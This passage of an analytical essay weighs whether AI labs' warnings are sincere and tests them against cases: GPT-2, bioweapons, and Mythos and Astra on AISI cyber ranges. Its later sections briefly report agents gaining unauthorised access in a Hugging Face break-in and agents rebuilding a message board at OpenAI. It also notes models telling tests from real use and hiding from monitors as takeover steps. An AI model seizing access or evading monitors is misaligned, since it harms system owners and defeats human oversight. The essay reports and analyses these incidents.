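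A better-documented link appears in METR's own list of its funding, which includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Tallinn's support doesn't show that he influenced any of METR's findings, but an evaluator that wants the public's trust should explain such a connection prominently.

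Other groups besides METR have such ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes staff moving between labs, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and asks whether people would trust a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's rules overlook recent jobs at a lab and pending job offers. The rules also can't prevent an evaluator from being lenient in the hope of getting access again.

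These criticisms are a good reason to want publicly funded evaluators with a legal right to enter labs. They are much weaker evidence that the warnings are a sales strategy. A captured evaluator would probably make Anthropic look safe, and the company would gain most if people thought that AI in general was dangerous but Claude was not. METR's recent work doesn't fit that pattern well. Its October finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up was alarming for safety, though it may have pleased investors.

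### Danger as an advertisement

Many critics on the left think the warnings are hype. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that talk of human extinction serves AI companies by making their products seem far more capable than they are, while real people suffer from wrongful arrests, surveillance and bad automated decisions. Quartz made a milder charge about Amodei's January essay. It allowed that the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Claude got a product update the same day.

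The timing is weak evidence of a business strategy. If Anthropic announces something on half of all working days, an essay published on a random working day has a 50 percent chance of coinciding with an announcement. A better test would be whether warnings bring in customers or investors, but that is hard to measure. A bank might be impressed by a model that could break into any network but still not want it near its own systems.

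In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping beliefs, including transhumanism and longtermism, which they link historically to eugenics. They argue that believers who fear AGI and believers who long for it both help to justify building it, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. This argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, and it would explain why a lab founder can sincerely fear AGI and keep building it. But the theory is hard to refute, because both hope and fear count as support for it. The historical link to eugenics also doesn't show whether the beliefs are true.

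### A shield against lawsuits

Sacks accused the labs of wanting "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". This could happen under American law. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that people injured by a medical device often can't sue its maker under state law if federal regulators approved the device before it went on sale. A year later, the Court let a patient sue over a drug that regulators had also approved. How far an approval process would protect AI labs from lawsuits therefore depends heavily on how Congress writes the law.

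A warning by itself doesn't give a lab this protection, except perhaps against shareholders. It may make the lab easier to sue, because a company that has spent years saying its models could help hackers would struggle to claim that a cyberattack was unforeseeable. Readers can check this charge by looking at whether the bills a lab supports would still let victims go to court. Amodei's November principles would let states go beyond a federal minimum, which is a good sign, but they don't settle what would happen to lawsuits.

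Sacks also argued that the threat of lawsuits gives OpenAI and Anthropic a selfish reason to slow down, since customers don't want models that behave unpredictably. If he is right, some safety work is simply good business, which makes it less admirable but equally useful.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. Its reasoning is plausible because a legislature can hold only so many hearings. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, objects that a disaster on that scale deserves attention even if it is unlikely. That is a reason to pay attention to future risks as well as current ones, but it doesn't show that people can manage both.

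The best evidence on this point comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

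Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. All participants then rated various harms. In the first study, they rated whether AI was capable of causing them. In the second, they rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter. In the third, they answered all of these questions.

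The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study, concern about AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

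In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so chance alone would produce three or four results that look significant at the usual 5 percent level. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance, and the larger third study found no such effect.

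These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people worry less about other things, at least right afterward. They don't show how senators divide their time or how foundations divide their money, which is closer to what the critics fear. Recent politics gives some reason to doubt that extinction warnings divert that time and money either. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he signed a law to protect children from harmful companion chatbots. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that public anger about data centers and fear of rogue AI agents were merging into one larger movement in 2026.

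AI Now's concern about weak federal law is harder to dismiss. If Congress passed a narrow law on catastrophic risk that also stopped states from regulating bias or surveillance, concern about extinction would have displaced concern about present harms in the law, regardless of public opinion.

### What they wrote in private

People who invent a danger for the public have little reason to describe it to each other in private. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026, made many of their private messages public. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk a plan for a lab and wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all," according to PC Gamer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that trial evidence also showed the two had agreed to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook. Musk testified that OpenAI grew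 out of an argument in which Google's Larry Page criticized him for putting human survival above that of AI.

In February 2023, Altman texted Musk that it hurt when Musk publicly attacked OpenAI. Musk apologized but wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to Fortune (2026).

These messages are good evidence that the concern is older than the products. They are less conclusive about Altman's motives, because he was pitching to Musk, a wealthy potential donor who had already spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. The emails also show plenty of ordinary ambition. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding so that it would not sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook.

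In private journals not written for an audience, Brockman wrote about wanting to make $1 billion and called OpenAI's nonprofit mission "a lie", according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. The journals are damaging evidence about financial motives and about how OpenAI presented its legal structure, but they don't show that Brockman thought the danger was invented.

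### People with less to gain

The idea that machines might escape human control is older than the labs, as the work of Good, Omohundro and Bostrom shows. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. In 2023, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks.

Some people have been willing to lose money to give warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the requirement and let him keep the shares.

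All of these people have interests. Academics gain attention and grants from an urgent problem, and some safety groups depend on one for most of their work. The critics have interests too. Bender and Hanna have written a book about AI hype, and the *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Sacks had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while he advised the White House. He denied any conflict of interest. Having an interest is not enough to discredit a view, since almost everyone in the debate has one.

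### What each motive predicts

A fully sincere lab and a fully cynical one would often issue the same press release, but they would probably behave differently when a rule works against their interests or when they think nobody is watching.

| Evidence | If sincere | If strategic | If mixed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Same fears as in public | Little sign of fear | Fear alongside money and rivalry | Mixed |
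| Strict rules on catastrophic harm (SB 1047) | Support, even at some cost | Oppose rules that would bind the lab | Ask for softer rules, then support them | OpenAI: strategic. Anthropic: mixed |
| Milder rules (SB 53) | Support | Support if rivals pay more | Support | Anthropic backed it, which fits all three |
| Slowing down alone | Yes, if it would reduce the risk | Only if it costs nothing | Short or partial delays | Mixed |
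| Outside evaluators | Independent ones with real power | Friendly ones the lab can dismiss | Capable ones with some ties | Mixed |
| Message to different audiences | Much the same | Whatever suits each audience | Same core, softer in places | Mixed |
| People who leave | Many keep warning | Most stop | Some keep warning | Several prominent ones kept warning, which fits sincere or mixed |

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is the clearest evidence that the warnings are strategic, but a company could also sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. Anthropic's record is more consistent with its warnings, although it has mostly backed rules it could easily follow. Thousands of people work at these companies, and some of them disagree in public, so a lab may not have a single motive.

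People at AI labs can have mixed motives without being hypocrites. Matuschak complained in *Anthropic* (2023) that the company's main statement on safety never discussed the "enormous net incentives to accelerate" that its founders, funders and employees would face. Someone in that position may sincerely come to believe that the safest course is also the one that makes the company rich. Alberto, who considers Amodei mostly honest, points out that Amodei was calling for regulation long before he had any power to shape it. Even so, Amodei could be honest and still be mistaken in a way that benefits his company.

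### Why motive doesn't settle the question

Suppose someone thinks, from other evidence, that there is a 10 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous. They believe a lab would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if AI were extremely dangerous and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. When the lab warns them, their estimate should rise to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27), or 25 percent. If they then learn that the lab would have issued the warning 90 percent of the time in either case, because warnings are good for business, the warning is no longer evidence of danger and their estimate should return to 10 percent.

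Proof that a warning was pure marketing should not reduce the estimated odds of serious harm to zero. It would remove one piece of evidence, but the rest would remain, including break-ins, experiments and the arguments of people outside the companies.

An interested party can also be right. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them. It was developing substitutes and stood to gain if its competitors had to give up the old products. But the damage to the ozone layer was real, and the 1987 treaty that followed has been one of the most successful in history. Economists call coalitions of self-interested and principled supporters "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers who profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales and the preachers who wanted the bans on principle.

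An AI company's commercial interest in a law is a good reason to read the law carefully. If Anthropic helps write a rule on frontier AI, lawmakers should find out which rivals would bear its costs, who would choose the evaluators, and whether injured people could still sue. But they could not judge from those answers how dangerous the next model will be.

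## Are the warnings overstated?

A lab's motives for issuing a warning don't show whether the warning is accurate. Enough time has passed to compare some of the labs' warnings with what happened. Three are specific enough to check: OpenAI's about GPT-2 in 2019, Amodei's about biological weapons in 2023, and Anthropic's about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They are a small, hand-picked sample, and none was a prediction of extinction.

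### GPT-2 and fake news

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, it released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and phishing messages, but it gave no date by which this would happen. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months, though many headlines described a machine too dangerous to release.

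OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version's, so by the fall OpenAI was withholding very little.

OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2, and Altman now calls the worry misplaced. Its decision to withhold the full model is unlikely to explain why the harm didn't appear. In August 2019, two recent computer science graduates published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing time, and no flood of fake news followed. OpenAI was right about the kind of harm, since machine-written spam and phishing became common after much better chatbots arrived in late 2022. The false alarm also did little damage, because it only made researchers wait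 nine months for the full model.

### Biological weapons within two to three years

In Senate testimony on July 25, 2023, Amodei gave a warning with a time frame, which ended in July 2026. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI of the time could supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers and governments added safeguards.

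Nobody has publicly reported a large biological attack carried out with AI's help, but that doesn't disprove Amodei's forecast, which was about what AI would be able to do. He was close on written knowledge. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. He was less accurate about hands-on skill. The novice trial found no significant benefit from models of mid-2025, so his phrase "all the missing pieces" was too strong for beginners using those models. Nobody has published a comparable trial of the much stronger models of 2026.

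In December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, still called it an "emerging" risk that rogue actors might use AI to develop weapons, including biological ones, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

A year without a large biological attack is only weak evidence that the warnings are overstated. Suppose one expert thinks AI has raised the yearly chance of such an attack to 10 percent, and another thinks the chance is 1 percent. The chance of a year without an attack is 90 percent if the first expert is right and 99 percent if the second is. After one such year, someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right should lower the first expert's chance of being right from 50 percent to 48 percent.

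### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave only selected organizations access. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company described "a leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to secure important software. Anthropic set no firm date for the harm it feared, but giving defenders early access makes sense only if attackers will soon have similar tools.

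AISI's tests are the best independent evidence on Mythos Preview's abilities. AISI uses both single puzzles and "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to combine many steps into a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level puzzles; before April 2025, no model could solve any. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that concerns industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

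These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. AISI could not say whether well-defended networks were at risk.

Anthropic's lead was brief. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* pointed out that OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 to the general public. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. No catastrophe followed, and skeptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated.

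Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, traced part of this dispute to comparisons that used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners had received a stronger version. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

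There is less evidence of a large improvement in finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's credits were also paying for much more searching. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

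AISI's broader measurements make it hard to dismiss the whole episode as hype. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. However, the tests included only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could no longer show the limit of its ability.

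### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route to success. The model starts on one computer without login details for the company's systems and has to gain administrative control of the research domain.

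AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models had solved it by December 1. The table shows how results on the three ranges changed during 2026.

| Published | Range | Model | Complete solutions | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 | |
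| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the improvement is clear. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, though, since one that succeeded 78 percent of the time would have a 5 percent chance of such a streak.

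Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- No security team, human or AI, was there to respond to the intrusion.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked poorly in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
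- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems from the start.

Because of the router mistake, the result shows what these models can do once partly inside a network, but not whether they could get in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version of the simulation.

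Other factors could mean the result understates the danger. AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' performance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model's average success rate at evading detection was 52 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. Evasion is the skill that matters most when somebody is watching the network, and Zero Energy did not test it against a live security team.

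The two evaluations also show that whether a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level can depend on what counts as a "hardened" target. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The results in Zero Energy come close to that description, but Irregular's tests of fully hardened targets do not show that a model meets it.

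Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027. This fits AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found in July that such models were four to seven months behind. Restricting a model like Mythos Preview therefore delays the spread of its abilities by only about half a year, which is useful if defenders spend that time fixing their systems.

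IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some took services offline or gave attackers a foothold, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and ordinary attackers could already have done the same. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A November attack on Britain's welfare ministry did not stop benefit payments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though investigators had not said which ones.

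Eight months after Anthropic's warning, its claim about hacking ability looks mostly right, and rivals have since gone further. The severe damage that would have justified the most alarming headlines has not happened.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best general argument that the warnings are exaggerated, and the argument doesn't depend on any one forecast. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed most of the economy but took decades to do it and left people in charge. A "normal" technology can still be important, but in their view people can govern AI with methods they already know, and superintelligence is a poor guide to policy.

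Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from its power to change the world around it, which depends on access, money and authority. An AI that designs excellent bridges can't build one without land, permits and a construction crew. They expect organizations to give AI authority gradually, after it has proved reliable in less important work. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would probably show this in a small job before anyone trusted it with a large one. They also want organizations to use ordinary controls, such as audits, narrow permissions and automatic cutoffs.

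They also argue that adoption is slow even when invention is fast. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can be fatal have more reason for caution. Outside researchers tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed two-thirds of cases. In a 2024 survey, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of all working hours.

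Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses against misuse where an attack would do its damage. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. Software updates and DNA order screening work similarly. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, partly because a society that relies on that restriction has little protection when it fails.

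The hacking tests support some of this. Zero Energy measured capability on a network that nobody was defending, and the NCSC's advice afterward was almost entirely about downstream defenses, such as fixing flaws within hours and monitoring for intruders. Haigh admitted that none of the advice was new. Defenses therefore exist, but many organizations have had years to adopt them and haven't.

The argument about slow adoption applies less to attackers than to hospitals. A criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval and can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten. AI labs have also adopted AI very quickly, as Anthropic's figures on code written by Claude show. Slow adoption could therefore delay many of the benefits while doing less to slow hacking or AI research.

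The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for the distinction between capability and power, because the agents used their hacking skill to gain access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had neglected an ordinary control, since a monitor it already used elsewhere would have raised the alarm. That is a good reply, but it makes safety depend on every developer applying such controls every time.

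On November 10, 2026, they published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. The three call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They still argue that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defense.

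Much of the disagreement between this group and Amodei is therefore now about how soon better AI will change the world outside the lab and whether progress will continue to superintelligence, rather than whether AI will improve quickly. The group's own distinction suggests that hacking will be one of the first problems, since a model can easily check whether it has obtained a password. Running a country, or overthrowing its government, is much more open-ended.

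### LeCun's objections

LeCun rejects more of the argument than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not lead to human-level intelligence because they lack a good model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. In 2024 he wrote that researchers should have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently works on controlling AI smarter than people.

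One of his technical arguments is that a language model's errors build up. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of ruining the answer, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has about one chance in 22,000.

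The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't notice and fix its mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Even if the model wrote only one in a hundred of these and read the rest, a 78 percent success rate would be possible under the formula only if fewer than one written token in about three million ruined the attempt. The model much more likely made many mistakes and recovered from them.

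Another of LeCun's predictions has failed. In January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. By the following year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. Such failures don't show that language models will reach human-level intelligence, but his predictions about their limits deserve at least as much skepticism as the labs' warnings. He also has a commercial interest, since he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company developing an alternative to language models.

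LeCun's objections to the takeover scenario are stronger, because they don't depend on what language models can do. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people seek dominance because they evolved as a social species. They said that intelligence alone doesn't produce that drive and that engineers have no need to build it in. LeCun also expects developers to make AI safe through gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines, and to build limits into a system's goals.

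Defenders of the warnings reply that an AI could seek power without an instinct for dominance if power would help it do its task, an idea called instrumental convergence. LeCun is right that this doesn't make a takeover likely. But his jet engine comparison holds only if people survive each failure and can still correct the design, which proponents of the control argument dispute.

### What an international panel concluded

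The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the broadest review of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, led more than 100 experts in writing it, with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organizations. The report found that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of human control, although they were improving in relevant areas. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss was, and it did not argue that catastrophe was probable.

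This supports skeptics who think talk of an imminent takeover was premature, but not the conclusion that governments can wait. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. It also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

The panel's account of AI's abilities is already somewhat out of date, because it came out two months before Mythos Preview and ten months before the Zero Energy results. AISI had expected AI to take longer to beat Zero Energy, so a cautious public body can underestimate AI's abilities as well as exaggerate them.

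### When a warning changes the outcome

A good warning can look false because people acted on it. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more fixing programs that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Some countries that prepared much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few problems, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. But they benefited from software that others had already fixed.

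The comparison between countries is useful because anyone can otherwise excuse a failed warning by saying that the precautions worked. Testing that explanation requires a case in which people faced the same danger without the same precautions.

The graduates' copy of GPT-2 is such a case, and there the excuse fails. GPT-5.5 is a partial case for Mythos Preview. Its release shows that disaster could be avoided without restricting access to a few partners, but OpenAI had its own safeguards. Anthropic's partners also fixed flaws before attackers could use them, and nobody knows how many attacks that prevented. Downloadable models will be the best comparison for biology, because users can often remove their safeguards. If such models reach the abilities that worried Anthropic and remain available for several years without an attack, the case for a large and immediate danger will be much weaker.

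Labs could make this easier by saying in advance what they expect to happen without precautions, and by when. Amodei came closest in 2023, when he specified an ability, a time frame and a condition.

### Confusing billions of dollars with extinction

The most common mistake on both sides is to treat evidence about one size of harm as evidence about another. Burnham used the attack on the welfare ministry to support his warning that humans must keep control of AI. But nothing made public about the attack suggests that an AI system had escaped anyone's control. As far as anyone knows, people used AI as a tool, which is a reason to improve security but is little evidence of whether AI could take over.

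Suppose criminals used a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to break into 1,000 companies, spending $168 on each break-in and doing $10 million of damage to each company. For $168,000, they would cause $10 billion in losses, about as much as NotPetya and ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe. Such an attack might kill nobody. To threaten human survival, an AI would also have to kill people on every continent, or take power and keep it while billions of people tried to stop it, and hacking tests don't measure whether it could do either.

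Skeptics make the same mistake in reverse when they treat GPT-2's harmlessness, or the quiet months after GPT-5.5's release, as evidence that AI will never threaten humanity. The extinction argument concerns much more capable systems, so both its supporters and its critics would have expected humanity to survive GPT-2. LeCun's argument that AI has no natural wish to dominate is a reason to doubt a takeover, but a criminal could still do harm with an AI that follows instructions.

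Smaller incidents are relevant to extinction risk when they involve a step that a takeover would also require, such as hiding from monitors or regaining access after people have cut it off. By that standard, the incident at OpenAI in which agents rebuilt their message board is more relevant than a ransomware attack that costs a thousand times as much.
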